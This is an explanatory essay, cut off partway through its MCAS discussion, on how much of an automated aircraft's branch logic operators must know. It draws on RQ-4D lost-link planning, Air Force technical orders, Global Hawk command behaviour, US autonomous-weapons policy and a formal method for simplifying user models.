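# How much of an automated aircraft's decision logic its operators must know: technical orders, branch plans and the limits of written contingencies

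## Automated branches, operators and technical orders

Automated aircraft are programmed with instructions for what to do when something goes wrong. Air forces and airlines have traditionally expected the people responsible for these aircraft to learn the instructions in advance, largely from official manuals. How much of the aircraft's logic they need to know, and whether any manual could contain all of it, are old questions in aviation that have become harder as the software has grown.

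The RQ-4D Phoenix, a version of the Global Hawk surveillance drone that NATO operates from Sigonella in Italy, is a simple example. Its pilot sits on the ground and directs it with a keyboard and mouse over a data link. When the link drops, the aircraft flies on without commands. It may turn, descend or change speed, and it often flies to a holding area that the crew chose beforehand and circles there until the link returns. In *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse*, Cantwell (2021), the commander of the NATO force, writes that such interruptions are certain to happen, usually at the worst moment, and concludes that the pilot must always be able to anticipate what the aircraft will do next.

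To anticipate what the aircraft will do after its link fails, the pilot has to know what somebody programmed beforehand. In Cantwell's example, the crew has programmed the aircraft to hold for three hours and then return to base, but it has only two hours of fuel left. It will run out of fuel while holding and crash, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The instruction may have been sensible at take-off and gone out of date during the flight, which is why Cantwell wants pilots to keep revising it. A storm over the holding area, or a new anti-aircraft missile site near it, can also make the plan outdated.

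### Branches, modes and mental models

The operator of an automated aircraft is the person responsible for it while it works, whether from a cockpit, a ground station or another aircraft. Lost link is the loss of the data connection between an uncrewed aircraft and its operator, after which the aircraft acts on its own. A branch is a course of action that an automated system takes if a stated condition holds, such as "if the link drops, fly to the holding area" or "if three hours have passed, return to base".

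Several branches together make a decision tree, a written or drawn series of questions in which each answer leads to the next question or to an action. The RQ-4D's landing logic would fit on a small one. The aircraft lands itself, but it goes around (breaks off the approach and climbs away) if its systems detect a problem with the navigation solution, the approach angle or the balance of fuel. The first question on the tree could be whether the navigation solution is good enough. If it isn't, the aircraft goes around. If it is, the next question is whether the approach angle is right, and the remaining checks follow in the same way until the aircraft lands.

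The pilot can also switch the automatic go-around off. Cantwell reports that pilots do this when they meet ice on the way down, because a go-around would make the aircraft climb, and perhaps hold, in the same dangerous conditions. If a fuel imbalance occurs late in the approach, the aircraft climbs away when the function is on, but keeps descending when it is off unless the pilot commands a go-around manually. On and off are two modes, or states of the automation that determine how it responds to a given input or event. An operator who knows both branches can still predict the wrong one after losing track of which mode is active.

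An operator's mental model is what the operator believes about how a system works and what it will do next. It can be useful most of the time without being complete or even true. When it fails, the automation does something the operator did not expect, which is called an automation surprise.

An operator who understands all of an aircraft's decision logic may still not know which branch it is about to follow, and this matters near a border. The RQ-4D flies above 50,000 feet and banks at less than 20 degrees, so its turns often have a radius of more than five miles. It has several redundant data links, but switching from a failed link to a backup takes time. During the switch, the aircraft continues at 350 knots on the pilot's last input, possibly towards a country it must not enter, and the pilot may not know whether a new command will get through or the lost-link branch is about to start.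 Cantwell's remedy is to turn off all the backup links. The aircraft is then either receiving commands over the primary link or flying its lost-link profile, which near a border means an immediate turn away. The crew accepts some loss of reliability in order to have fewer possibilities to consider.

### From branch plans to automatic branches

Military planners use "branch" in a related sense, for choices that people make. In US joint planning doctrine, which guides how the American services plan operations together, a branch is an option prepared for an anticipated event, such as an enemy counterattack or the loss of a port. The main plan stays in place, and the branch plan sets out what the force will do instead if the event occurs.

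With a branch plan of this kind, a commander learns of the event, judges whether it resembles what the staff had in mind, and then orders the branch, adapts it or decides not to use it. Loading a mission plan into an aircraft removes the commander's decision. The planner still chooses the holding area, the waiting time and the route home, but the aircraft's computer starts the branch as soon as it detects the condition. When the link is lost, there is little alternative, because the person who might have reconsidered cannot communicate with the aircraft.

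So the judgement has to be made before the flight, or at least before the link fails. This is demanding because the facts a commander would weigh are often ones the aircraft cannot. According to Cantwell, the RQ-4D depends on human input about borders, threats, fuel and the degradation of its own systems. Engineers could reduce this dependence, for instance by building an aircraft that stays within assigned borders or avoids missile sites. In Cantwell's experience, however, each new set of sensors or automatic inputs costs millions of dollars to develop and certify as airworthy, and keeping a human involved is often cheaper. When no human can be involved, Cantwell wants the aircraft's programmed behaviour to be safe and effective "but most of all, predictable".

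### What a technical order is

For an automated aircraft to be predictable, somebody must tell its operator what the program will do. The US Air Force does this mainly through technical orders, which are official documents on how to operate or maintain equipment. The Air Force's *AF Technical Order System* (2024), itself a technical order, applies the term to all manuals the service develops or acquires for its own people to use in operating, maintaining, inspecting, modifying or managing centrally acquired systems. Manuals written by contractors or commercial manufacturers also count once the Air Force adopts them.

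The Air Force publishes technical orders under the authority of its civilian head, the Secretary of the Air Force. Air Force Materiel Command implements and manages the technical order system. The program manager for each aircraft assigns an agency to manage that aircraft's orders, and designated content managers and equipment specialists are responsible for keeping each order current and accurate.

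The U.S. Air Force has stated that compliance with technical orders is mandatory. They rank sixth in a hierarchy of seven, below public law, defence acquisition regulations, Defense Department publications, Air Force publications and those of the major commands. But if a detailed technical procedure in an Air Force instruction conflicts with the technical order for that equipment, personnel must follow the technical order and ask for the procedure to be removed from the instruction. A technical order for a specific system also overrides a general one. A unit that cannot comply with the rules of the technical order system must request a waiver, which can last at most a year.

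The most relevant technical orders here are flight manuals and maintenance manuals. A flight manual describes an aircraft's systems, limits, and normal and emergency procedures. Civil aircraft have similar manuals. In the Air Force's numbering, the basic flight manual belongs to the "-1" series, and related volumes cover subjects such as cargo loading and weapons delivery. Maintenance manuals, which include job guides and wiring diagrams, give technicians step-by-step procedures for testing, repairing, adjusting and replacing parts. A technician with a faulty data-link receiver needs the procedure for testing and replacing it, while the pilot needs to know what the aircraft will do if the receiver fails in the air.

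Checklists are abridged technical orders that list the steps in the most practical sequence. The U.S. Air Force allows a checklist where doing steps out of order could injure people or damage equipment, or where different kinds of specialists must work together. It accepts that some tasks will have no checklist.

The U.S. Air Force's *Flight Manuals Program* (2026), a 2019 instruction with a newer supplement for Air Combat Command, requires crew members to follow the flight manual and its checklists whenever they operate the aircraft. The flight manual prevails over any other source with conflicting data, including a computer performance program whose figure differs from a manual calculation. Only the flight manual manager for that type of aircraft may add, delete or change a procedure, and the manager cannot delegate this power to the major command that flies the aircraft or to the engineer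 for the type.

All these rules determine which document a crew should believe, but in flight the aircraft follows its code, even if the code differs from the document. The U.S. Air Force manages embedded computer programs, the software built into equipment, outside its standard system for managing technical orders. The code that carries out a branch and the page that describes it therefore reach the aircraft separately, and they agree only if people keep both up to date. As precautions, the Air Force requires procedures to stop crews from operating new or modified equipment without matching technical data, and it bars unverified flight manual data from operational use.

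A manual also has to be general. It can explain how a lost-link function works on every aircraft of a type, but the holding area for a particular flight is in the mission plan. To predict what the aircraft will do, an operator needs both documents and has to know the aircraft's current mode.

### Rules, replanning and learned policies

The discussion so far assumes that somebody wrote the branch, which is true of rule-based automation, software that follows conditions and actions written by its designers. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a study from the office of the U.S. Air Force's chief scientist, uses a definition of traditional automation that fits this case, in which the system can perform only the specific actions its designers gave it. For onboard replanning, designers supply a goal, a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, and limits such as available fuel and forbidden airspace,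 and the software works out a new route when circumstances change. An operator can know the goal and the limits in advance, but not the route, because it does not exist until the computer calculates it. A learned policy, a mapping from situations to actions produced by training, may have no written rules at all. Its behaviour depends on numerical values adjusted during training, and engineers find out much of what it will do by testing it.

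*Autonomous Horizons*, the second volume of the Air Force study (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), uses the tax program TurboTax to illustrate expert systems, which are built from rules that specialists supply, and deep learning to illustrate a later wave of artificial intelligence. One could, with patience, print the rules of a tax program as a decision tree, but printing the numbers inside a trained network would give an operator almost nothing to work with. The U.S. Air Force had warned in 2015 that learning techniques would make systems harder to understand and verify, and that systems could come to differ because they had learned different lessons.

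An agent is software that chooses its own actions toward a commanded goal, using planning, a learned policy or both. A single aircraft can combine all these methods. For example, a fixed rule might detect a lost link and hand the choice of route to a planner. Engineers can also surround a complicated controller with run-time assurance, in which a simple, checked monitor takes over when the controller is about to leave safe limits. The operator may then be able to learn the monitor's few branches completely while knowing only how the controller usually behaves.

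### Four views of what operators need to know

People disagree about how much of the logic in an automated aircraft's software its operators should be given, and in what form. Nobody expects them to read the code, which in the F-35 fighter already exceeded eight million lines by 2015.

The most demanding view is that operators should know every branch the aircraft can take, since they can neither predict nor prevent one they don't know about. Others would teach operators only the logic they must act on and leave the rest to the designers. Some would instead have designers simplify the aircraft's logic and display its next actions until an operator can understand it. Others expect some behaviour to remain unforeseen however good the manual or the display, and would train operators to judge it against safe limits and the probabilities of what might happen next.

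## The case for knowing every branch in advance

People who want operators to know every branch often have in mind that a pilot on the ground cannot correct a surprise already under way as directly as a pilot in a cockpit can. Cantwell, a former F-16 fighter pilot, has stayed out of North Korean or Pakistani territory by making a hard 90-degree turn at four or five times the force of gravity, the last resort if maps and GPS failed to keep the aircraft out of forbidden airspace. An RQ-4D pilot has to send any correction over a data link, and the loss of that link may be what caused the surprise, so the pilot needs to know beforehand how the aircraft will respond.

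Cantwell writes that the pilot "must always anticipate the aircraft's immediate actions". This covers only the next action, but the link can fail at any moment, and the next action depends on where the aircraft is, how it is configured and what the crew last loaded. A pilot who can always anticipate it must know the right branch for the climb, the border, the holding area and the approach. Over a whole flight, that comes close to knowing every branch the flight could trigger. It doesn't require knowing every line of code, and supporters can defend the view more easily if they leave the code out.

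Heather Penney, who flew F-16s in the Air National Guard and now works at the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, has made a similar argument about uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unclear Definitions Risk to Success in Fielding Autonomous Aircraft*, Penney told reporters that pilots will not trust machine wingmen unless they understand exactly how the aircraft will behave in a range of circumstances. People across the field always told Penney that lack of trust was the greatest risk to getting such aircraft into service. Penney, Olsen and Deptula (2022) predict in *Beyond Pixie Dust* that pilots will resist using these aircraft if they cannot rely on them to behave as expected.

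Penney and colleagues support the demand that pilots be able to foresee what a machine will do, but pilots could do so branch by branch only for the rule-based part of the machine. The researchers distinguish rule-based automation from autonomy, which they associate with machine learning and describe as more adaptive and "surprising". The wingmen they want would have a good deal of autonomy, so nobody could give pilots a full list of their branches. The researchers also don't think pilots should have to learn programming. They propose describing an aircraft's behaviour through tasks that pilots already recognise: flying and navigating, carrying out the mission, and working with other aircraft. Each task would have five levels of autonomy.

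Supporters of the strict view can claim four benefits. Operators could predict what the aircraft will do when a condition changes. They could take over in time, because they would recognise an unsuitable branch before the aircraft had gone far along it. They could plan better, since a crew that reads through the branches before take-off can still move a holding area or shorten a wait. Responsibility would also be clearer, because a person who knew what the aircraft would do and sent it anyway can answer for the result. Cantwell and Penney argue from experience and conversation, and neither measures how much this knowledge improves an operator's performance.

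### How a flight manual describes the branches

The Air Force gives operators this knowledge mainly through the flight manual. Air Force flight manuals follow broadly the same plan, and much of the early text describes the aircraft's systems one at a time. Each description usually covers the system's controls and displays, power source, modes and effects of failure. A rule-based aircraft's branches belong in these descriptions, usually as ordinary sentences. An entry might read, "The aircraft goes around if it detects a fuel imbalance on the approach."

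Normal procedures then take the crew through a flight in order, from the first inspection to engine shutdown. They help the crew predict what the aircraft will do because they put it into a known state at each stage. A crew that has completed the approach steps knows which modes are on, or at least which should be.

Emergency procedures begin with something the crew can observe, such as a warning light, a vibration or a lost signal, and continue with steps that are often conditional. For example, the crew may have to shut down the engine if a warning light stays on but continue if it goes out. An automated aircraft's software has its own branches, and the crew has to know how these fit together with the branches in the procedures. Many procedures end with an instruction to land "as soon as possible", which generally means at the nearest suitable airfield, or "as soon as practical", which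 leaves the pilot more choice.

Crews memorise only the most urgent steps, which the Air Force calls boldface because manuals print them in heavy type. An engine fire just after take-off, for example, leaves no time to look for a page. Crews read the other steps from the checklist once the aircraft is under control. Even the Air Force, which makes its manuals mandatory, therefore expects crews to remember only a few actions and to find the rest quickly. This works less well for lost link, because a crew that looks up the lost-link profile after the link has failed can no longer change it.

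Warnings, cautions and notes appear beside the steps they concern. A warning marks something that could injure or kill people, a caution marks something that could damage equipment, and a note adds information that deserves emphasis. Crews often learn from them about a branch they would not have guessed from the name of a control.

Crews also find errors in the manual, and the Air Force has a process for correcting them. A crew member who discovers that a step is wrong, or that the aircraft does something the manual omits, submits a recommended change on a standard form. Reviewers pass it up to the flight manual manager, who decides whether to change the procedure. When a safety problem cannot wait for the next revision, the Air Force issues a supplement. Supporters of the strict view consider this process essential because it lets the Air Force turn one crew's discovery into a written branch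 for every later crew, though other crews still have the uncorrected manual until the change arrives.

### Fault-isolation trees

Maintenance orders contain the most literal decision trees in the technical order system. A fault-isolation tree starts with a symptom or a fault code from the aircraft's own test equipment. The technician makes a check, and the result leads to another check or a repair.

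Suppose a data-link receiver shows no signal. The technician might first check whether it has power. If it doesn't, the fault lies in the supply or its wiring. If it does, the technician feeds a test signal straight into the receiver. If the receiver still shows nothing, it probably needs replacing. If it responds normally, the fault is probably in the antenna or the cable. After the repair, the technician repeats the original check, because the first fault may have hidden a second one.

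A good troubleshooting tree saves work by ruling out several possible causes at once. If eight causes are equally likely, three checks that each halve the remaining causes will find the fault, while testing the parts one by one could take seven. Some parts fail more often than others, and some are much harder to reach, so engineers also consider probability and effort when they order the checks.

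These trees show what complete written logic can look like under favourable conditions. The aircraft is standing still, the list of parts is known, and a technician who reaches the end without finding the fault can ask an engineer. The technician also reasons from an effect back to its cause, while an operator in flight has less time and usually needs to reason from a condition to what the aircraft will do about it.

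### A lost-link tree, followed to the end

Cantwell's example of an aircraft that holds for three hours with fuel for two is simple enough to write out in full. Assume that the two hours of fuel are what the aircraft has when it reaches the holding area. Its plan then amounts to three questions:

1. Has the link failed? If not, continue the mission. If so, fly to the holding area and go to question 2.
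2. Has the link returned? If so, obey the pilot. If not, go to question 3.
3. Has the aircraft held for three hours? If so, return to base. If not, keep holding and go back to question 2.

The aircraft arrives and begins to circle. It keeps holding as long as the link is down and three hours have not passed. After two hours it runs out of fuel and the engine stops, an hour before the plan's branch for returning home would begin.

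The missing question, which belongs between questions 2 and 3, is whether the aircraft has more fuel than it needs to fly home with a reserve. If not, the aircraft returns to base at once, however long it has been holding. Otherwise, it goes on to the question about time.

Some invented figures show the difference. Let the flight home take 40 minutes and the reserve be 20 minutes. The aircraft can then hold for whichever is shorter, the programmed time or the fuel left after subtracting the flight home and the reserve:

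Holding time = min(180, 120 − 40 − 20) = 60 minutes.

On the second run, the aircraft circles for an hour, detects that it has only 60 minutes of fuel left and turns for home. It lands 40 minutes later with its reserve intact. If the designers had put the fuel question after the three-hour question, the aircraft would still have crashed, because it would have run out of fuel before the fuel check.

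The estimate of the flight home also has to be right. If a headwind stretches the return to 65 minutes, an aircraft that leaves with 60 minutes of fuel runs out five minutes before it arrives. The designers would need to include the wind in the calculation or choose a larger reserve.

Other lost-link plans end the hold when fuel runs low. Penney and colleagues describe a remotely piloted aircraft that, when its link fails, flies a triangular pattern until it nears minimum fuel and then returns to base. That plan avoids the three-hour mistake if whoever set the minimum allowed enough fuel for the trip home.

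A pilot could also have saved the aircraft without changing the tree, by reducing the waiting time from three hours to one before the link failed. The constant updates Cantwell insists on are much the same remedy. But the pilot would have to know that the aircraft does not compare its waiting time with its fuel. A pilot who assumed that any modern aircraft must make this check would have no reason to change the number. The example is good evidence for the strict view because the important fact is that a branch is missing, and an operator is unlikely to discover that by watching the aircraft fly normally.

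### What the Global Hawk does when the pilot intervenes

Operators also have to know what a command will do, since it can start a branch of its own. *Global Hawk Operational Overview*, an undated briefing by Molinari, a pilot of the aircraft, describes several ways to depart from the programmed mission. The pilot can change altitude and airspeed while the aircraft stays on its planned track, or can override the track and command a heading as well. But airspeed can fall no more than 10 knots below the programmed schedule, and under override control the aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 1,600 feet per minute.

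Four further commands hand the aircraft a larger task.

| Command | What the aircraft does | Terrain avoidance, according to Molinari |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend | Flies an elliptical holding pattern, with straight legs of one minute below 14,000 feet and a minute and a half above | Not guaranteed |
| Go to | Flies to a chosen waypoint, then resumes the mission plan | Not guaranteed until the aircraft passes the waypoint |
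| Return to base | Flies a contingency route from its stored plan | No warning given |
| Land | Joins the planned approach, or commits to landing if it is already on it | Not guaranteed |

The warnings about terrain make sense because planners can check a stored route against a map before take-off, but they cannot check a direct path from wherever the aircraft happens to be when the pilot selects "go to". That path may run into a mountain. The holding pattern that follows "suspend" carries the same warning, even though "suspend" sounds like the cautious choice for a pilot who wants time to think.

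"Land" has two possible outcomes, depending on the aircraft's position. The flight control system compares that position with the initial approach fix, the point where the planned approach begins. If the aircraft has not passed the fix, it flies straight there and follows the plan down to the runway. If it has passed the fix, it receives what Molinari calls a "must land" command, which prevents the automatic go-around that might otherwise occur late in the approach.

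A pilot may select "land" after the fix simply to confirm the intention to land, but the command also switches off the automatic go-around. If the aircraft then detects a problem that would normally make it climb away, it continues towards the runway. RQ-4D pilots who encounter ice switch off the automatic go-around deliberately, whereas a pilot who selects "land" may not realise they have done so, and the word itself does not indicate it. The 2021 crash of a Global Hawk is one of the accidents relevant to how well crews know such branches.

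Knowing a branch does not always give the pilot a way to change it. Engineers designed the Global Hawk to avoid unusual attitudes, such as extreme angles of bank or pitch, and gave it no means of recovering from one. According to Molinari, the pilot can then only wait to see whether the aircraft recovers by itself or terminate the flight. The pilot can predict what the aircraft will do but cannot take over in time. This knowledge is useful mainly to planners, who can keep the aircraft away from weather that might upset it.

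### When several things go wrong at once

An obvious objection to relying on manuals for all this appears in the manuals themselves. In the introduction to a flight manual, the Air Force customarily tells crews that the procedures suit most circumstances but are no substitute for sound judgement, and that multiple emergencies, bad weather or terrain may require crews to modify them. If the Air Force expects crews to depart from the procedures, it seems odd to define competence as knowing what they contain.

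Two sound instructions can conflict. On the RQ-4D, ice is a reason to switch off the automatic go-around, but a fuel imbalance late in the approach is a reason to leave it on. A pilot who has both problems must decide which danger is greater, and a procedure written for only one of them won't resolve that.

Defenders of the strict view can fairly reply that, to make that decision well, the pilot must know that both problems involve the same function and that any go-around will have to be manual once that function is switched off for the ice. The description of the system remains useful even when no procedure covers the situation. A crew improvising in an emergency may need to know the machine's logic better than a crew following a checklist does. Defenders can also reply that the objection conflates the situations a crew might meet with the computer's rules. Nobody can list every situation,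 but a rule-based computer follows the rules its designers gave it, even when two things fail at once.

That is a good reply for a crew that still has control, but an aircraft that has lost its link cannot adapt a procedure to unusual circumstances. If ice and a fuel imbalance coincide after the link has failed, the outcome depends on settings someone chose earlier, perhaps with only one of those problems in mind. On the strict view, operators must therefore know how branches combine as well as what each one does, which is much more to know than one would expect from the manual's separate entries.

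### Deciding in advance and answering for the result

The fullest defence of the claim about responsibility comes from work on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Devitt (2023) argues in *Meaningful Human Command* that people are morally responsible for a decision only if they made it freely, had the knowledge and capability to make it, and could reasonably foresee its consequences. On this account, a commander who could not have foreseen what a weapon would do is not morally responsible for the outcome.

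Some systems are difficult to supervise while they operate. A defence against incoming missiles may fire before a person has understood the threat. An undersea vehicle may do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention to it, and one person cannot follow every member of a swarm. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which people record what medical treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. It would record what an autonomous system may do in future circumstances, after commanders and experts had considered the matter without time pressure.

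Before signing one, the people responsible would work with the system in development, training, exercises and trials. Simulations could slow down a fast system so that they could examine each decision, or speed up a slow one enough to hold their attention. Devitt does not require commanders to know every branch, but they would learn from this work how the system tends to act, and would need enough confidence that it could identify legitimate targets.

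A lost-link profile is a modest version of the same idea, since people choose the aircraft's actions beforehand and the aircraft carries them out when nobody can intervene. The proposal's main weakness is that an advance control directive could go out of date, as the three-hour hold did, and a simulation covers only the circumstances somebody thought to include. Devitt offers a method for developing such directives and leaves the legal requirements, operational limits and risk assessment to be worked out for each system.

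### What US weapons policy requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the closest thing to an official American position on how well operators must understand an autonomous machine. It does not apply to unarmed platforms such as the RQ-4D surveillance aircraft. For weapons, it requires controls and displays that trained operators can readily understand, such as ones that clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. Operators must also receive feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

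The military services must make sure, through training, that a weapon's commanders and operators know how its autonomy works and what it can and can't do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval is fielded, three high-ranking officials must verify that adequate training exists and that operators and commanders use it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need.

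These requirements call for considerable understanding, but not knowledge of every branch. The Department of Defense comes closer to requiring that of testers. When software changes, they must look for new operating states and, where the department's testing director requires it, establish how the weapon behaves in each one. A change to the state transition matrix, which describes how a system can move from one state to another, may require a new operational test of the whole system. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", and before officials approve a weapon for fielding, tests must show that programmers can correct unintended behaviour quickly. The department evidently expects that some branches will be discovered only after the weapon is in service.

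In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording is best read as the policy at the time of the order. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon whether it had done enough analysis for such a quick revision. He said the existing directive has rigorous procedures to ensure that weapons "function as expected and intended", and warned that weakening them could lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians.

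The memorandum calls for training in the capabilities and limitations of current AI, and for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An operator could satisfy that definition by watching what a system does and stopping it in time, without knowing the branch in advance.

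## The case for telling operators only what they must act on

Airline pilots follow a collision-avoidance system's instructions to climb or descend without knowing how the manoeuvre was selected. Computers continuously adjust the fuel flow to the engines by rules that few pilots have seen. People who want shorter manuals would treat most of an automated aircraft's logic the same way. They would describe a branch of the logic only if knowing about it changes what the operator does, and would omit the rest even where engineers could describe it accurately.

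The best argument for telling operators only what they must act on is that each extra page takes training time away from the steps that matter and gives the crew more to search through in an emergency. Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, and Degani, who worked at NASA, accept in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* that a user who had every detail of a machine's behaviour could in principle always track it correctly. But the manuals would be huge and the burden on the user unmanageable. It is always easy to justify another branch, because a single one adds so little.

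Knowing what to cut is difficult. According to Heymann and Degani, designers decide by intuition and then rely on expensive simulation and testing to find their mistakes. The two researchers wanted a test that could show whether a shorter description was still good enough.

### Testing a shorter description

Their method first models the machine as a set of states, with an event triggering each transition between them. The user causes some events, such as button presses, and the machine or its surroundings cause the others.

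The designers then sort the states into the modes that the user must tell apart. A pilot might need to know whether the autopilot will climb or level off after a command, but not which of several internal states it passes through while climbing. The user must be able to identify the current mode and predict the next one.

Heymann and Degani represent what the manual, training and display convey to the user as a second machine, which they call the user model. Someone who had learned the manual perfectly would have this model in mind. It has fewer states than the real machine, and it may leave out some events or treat several as one.

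Finally, the designers run the two machines together. Both start in their initial states. Whenever an event occurs that the user can observe, both machines make the matching transition, and the designers check every combination of states that the pair can reach. They are looking for two faults:

- In an error state, the user model indicates one mode while the machine is in another.
- In a blocking state, the machine can make an observable transition that the user model doesn't contain. If the user triggers that transition, the manual has omitted an available action. If the machine triggers it, the user gets an automation surprise.

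The user model must also predict a single outcome for what comes next. If it does, and has neither fault, it is sufficient for the task, however much it omits.

### A transmission with eight states

Heymann and Degani apply this to a simplified semi-automatic vehicle transmission with three speeds: low, medium and high. The driver pushes a lever up for a higher speed and down for a lower one. Within each speed, the transmission shifts by itself between torque settings. Low has three settings (L1, L2 and L3), medium has two (M1 and M2) and high has three (H1, H2 and H3), for a total of eight states, with 18 transitions between them. The driver has to know the current speed and the next one, but not the torque setting.

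A driver who knows only that the transmission is in low can't predict what pushing the lever up will do. Pushing up from L1 or L2 gives medium, but pushing up from L3 skips medium and gives high. The obvious manual would describe three states and tell the driver to push the lever up to go from low to medium, and again to go from medium to high. Those instructions work in medium and high, where the lever's effect on the speed is the same at every torque setting, but not in low.

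A designer might try to repair this by showing two versions of low, but Heymann and Degani's check finds a mistake after two events. In this design, an automatic upshift changes the display from Low-1 to Low-2. According to the manual, pushing the lever up gives medium from Low-1 and high from Low-2. The transmission starts in L1 and shifts automatically to L2, so the display changes to Low-2. The driver then pushes the lever up and expects high, but the transmission goes to medium.

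L1 and L2 cannot be merged, even though pushing the lever up gives medium from both. After one more automatic upshift, a transmission in L1 moves to L2, where pushing up still gives medium, but one in L2 moves to L3, where it gives high. A driver who treated L1 and L2 as the same state would then not know whether pushing up would give medium or high.

Under Heymann and Degani's definition, two states are compatible, and a manual can treat them as one, if they belong to the same mode and every sequence of events possible from both leads to states that also share a mode. It isn't enough for them to respond alike to the next command.

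### How the reduction works

Designers could keep guessing at user models and checking them, but they might never find a correct one, and couldn't be sure that a correct one was the simplest. Heymann and Degani therefore devised an algorithm that starts with the complete machine and works out which states can merge:

1. List every pair of states and reject those whose members belong to different modes. The transmission has 28 pairs. This step rejects 21 of them and leaves seven.
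2. For each remaining pair, follow every event that can happen in both states and note which two states result. If the algorithm has already rejected that resulting pair, reject this one too.
3. Repeat the second step until it rejects nothing new. The remaining pairs are compatible.
4. Combine compatible states into the largest possible groups, and choose a set of groups that includes every state and has no group to spare.
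5. Draw the transitions between the groups. Then hide any event that never moves the machine from one group to another, and combine events that always have the same effect.

For the seven pairs left after the first step, the results are as follows.

| Pair | Difference that matters to the driver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 and L3 | Pushing up gives medium from L1, high from L3 | Keep separate |
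| L2 and L3 | Pushing up gives medium from L2, high from L3 | Keep separate |
| L1 and L2 | An automatic upshift leads to L2 or L3, which must stay separate | Keep separate |
| M1 and M2 | None | Merge |
| H1 and H2, H1 and H3, H2 and H3 | None | Merge all three |

The shortest correct description has five states: L1, L2, L3, medium and high. It must include every event, so the driver has to be able to see the automatic shifts as well as the lever's position. The manual can describe five states instead of eight, but it must keep L1, L2 and L3 separate, a distinction that a sensible writer would probably have cut.

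The saving is larger for another machine, which shrinks from nine states and 25 transitions to five states and 16 transitions. But one of its original states ends up in two groups, and Heymann and Degani acknowledge that their reduced models may be neither intuitive nor easy to relate to the underlying machine. This is a drawback for a manual because the algorithm minimises the number of states, while a pilot may find it easier to remember a longer description that follows how the system works than five categories that correspond to nothing in the aircraft.

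A bigger limitation is that the method treats the model of the machine and the list of tasks as correct. If the engineers' model leaves out sensor failures, a manual can pass every check and still mislead the crew when a sensor fails. Someone still has to decide what is relevant before the method can work out exactly what follows from that decision.

### The meaning of "operationally relevant"

Civil aviation has a rule based on much the same distinction. Section 25.1302 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers equipment that pilots of large civil aircraft use from their seats on the flight deck. eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* requires the equipment's "operationally-relevant behavior" to be "predictable and unambiguous", and its design to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The European equivalent, in EASA's *CS 25.1301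 Function and installation*, is worded almost identically.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, published *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* in 2013 as guidance that manufacturers don't have to follow. The circular distinguishes a system's behaviour as the crew perceives it from its internal logic, much of which the crew "does not know or need to know". Pilots should be able to tell what the system is doing and why, and what it will do in foreseeable circumstances. They need to know its limitations but not its computer code. The FAA's example of potentially ambiguous behaviour is an autopilot that responds differently to the same selection depending on which mode is already active, which is the problem with the lever in low.

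A manufacturer has to decide which behaviour is relevant and which circumstances are foreseeable. The FAA includes tasks in emergency procedures as well as in normal flight, which suggests a broad reading. But it exempts "automatic systems", which run with little or no human involvement, from the requirement to be predictable. Its examples are yaw dampers, which make small rudder movements to stop the nose swinging from side to side, and engine controllers.

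This leaves an awkward kind of system in between, which runs unnoticed when it works but which the crew must stop when it fails. Pilots can ignore it in normal operation, but during a failure it may matter more than anything else on the aircraft.

The rule also covers the design of equipment but not training, and it covers procedures only where other certification rules require it. The FAA assumes that a trained crew will use the equipment. But it warns that regulators used to accept designs known to cause errors because they expected training or procedures to compensate, and it now considers that approach often inappropriate.

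### MCAS and why pilots didn't know about it

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX was of this in-between kind. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up when it was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too great, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS, which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

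A few sentences would have been enough to explain MCAS to pilots as Boeing first delivered it. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully up and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down. When the angle fell, it moved the stabiliser back. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the angle still read high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds later. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could start this sequence.

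The flight crew's manual described none of this. Most explanations for the omission are secondhand. A writer on the aviation website Code7700 first supposed that Boeing considered MCAS similar enough to conventional stall protection to need no entry, then read that the company thought pilots were very unlikely ever to fly in the conditions where it operated. Code7700's *Case Study Lion Air 610* also mentions a commercial motive, avoiding a new certification and extra training.

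Supporters of short manuals would argue that crews didn't need to be told about MCAS. It was supposed to make the MAX handle like the 737s they already flew, and when it worked, they had nothing different to do.

Boeing had also considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it shouldn't. It assumed that pilots would notice the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column, and would immediately trim the other way. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabiliser, a failure they already trained for. The procedure is to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttles, set two switches to cut off the electric trim, and trim by hand.

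That procedure works whichever system is driving the stabiliser. Boeing reasoned that a crew that recognised the runaway would do the same thing whether or not they knew about MCAS. It therefore classified the failure in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

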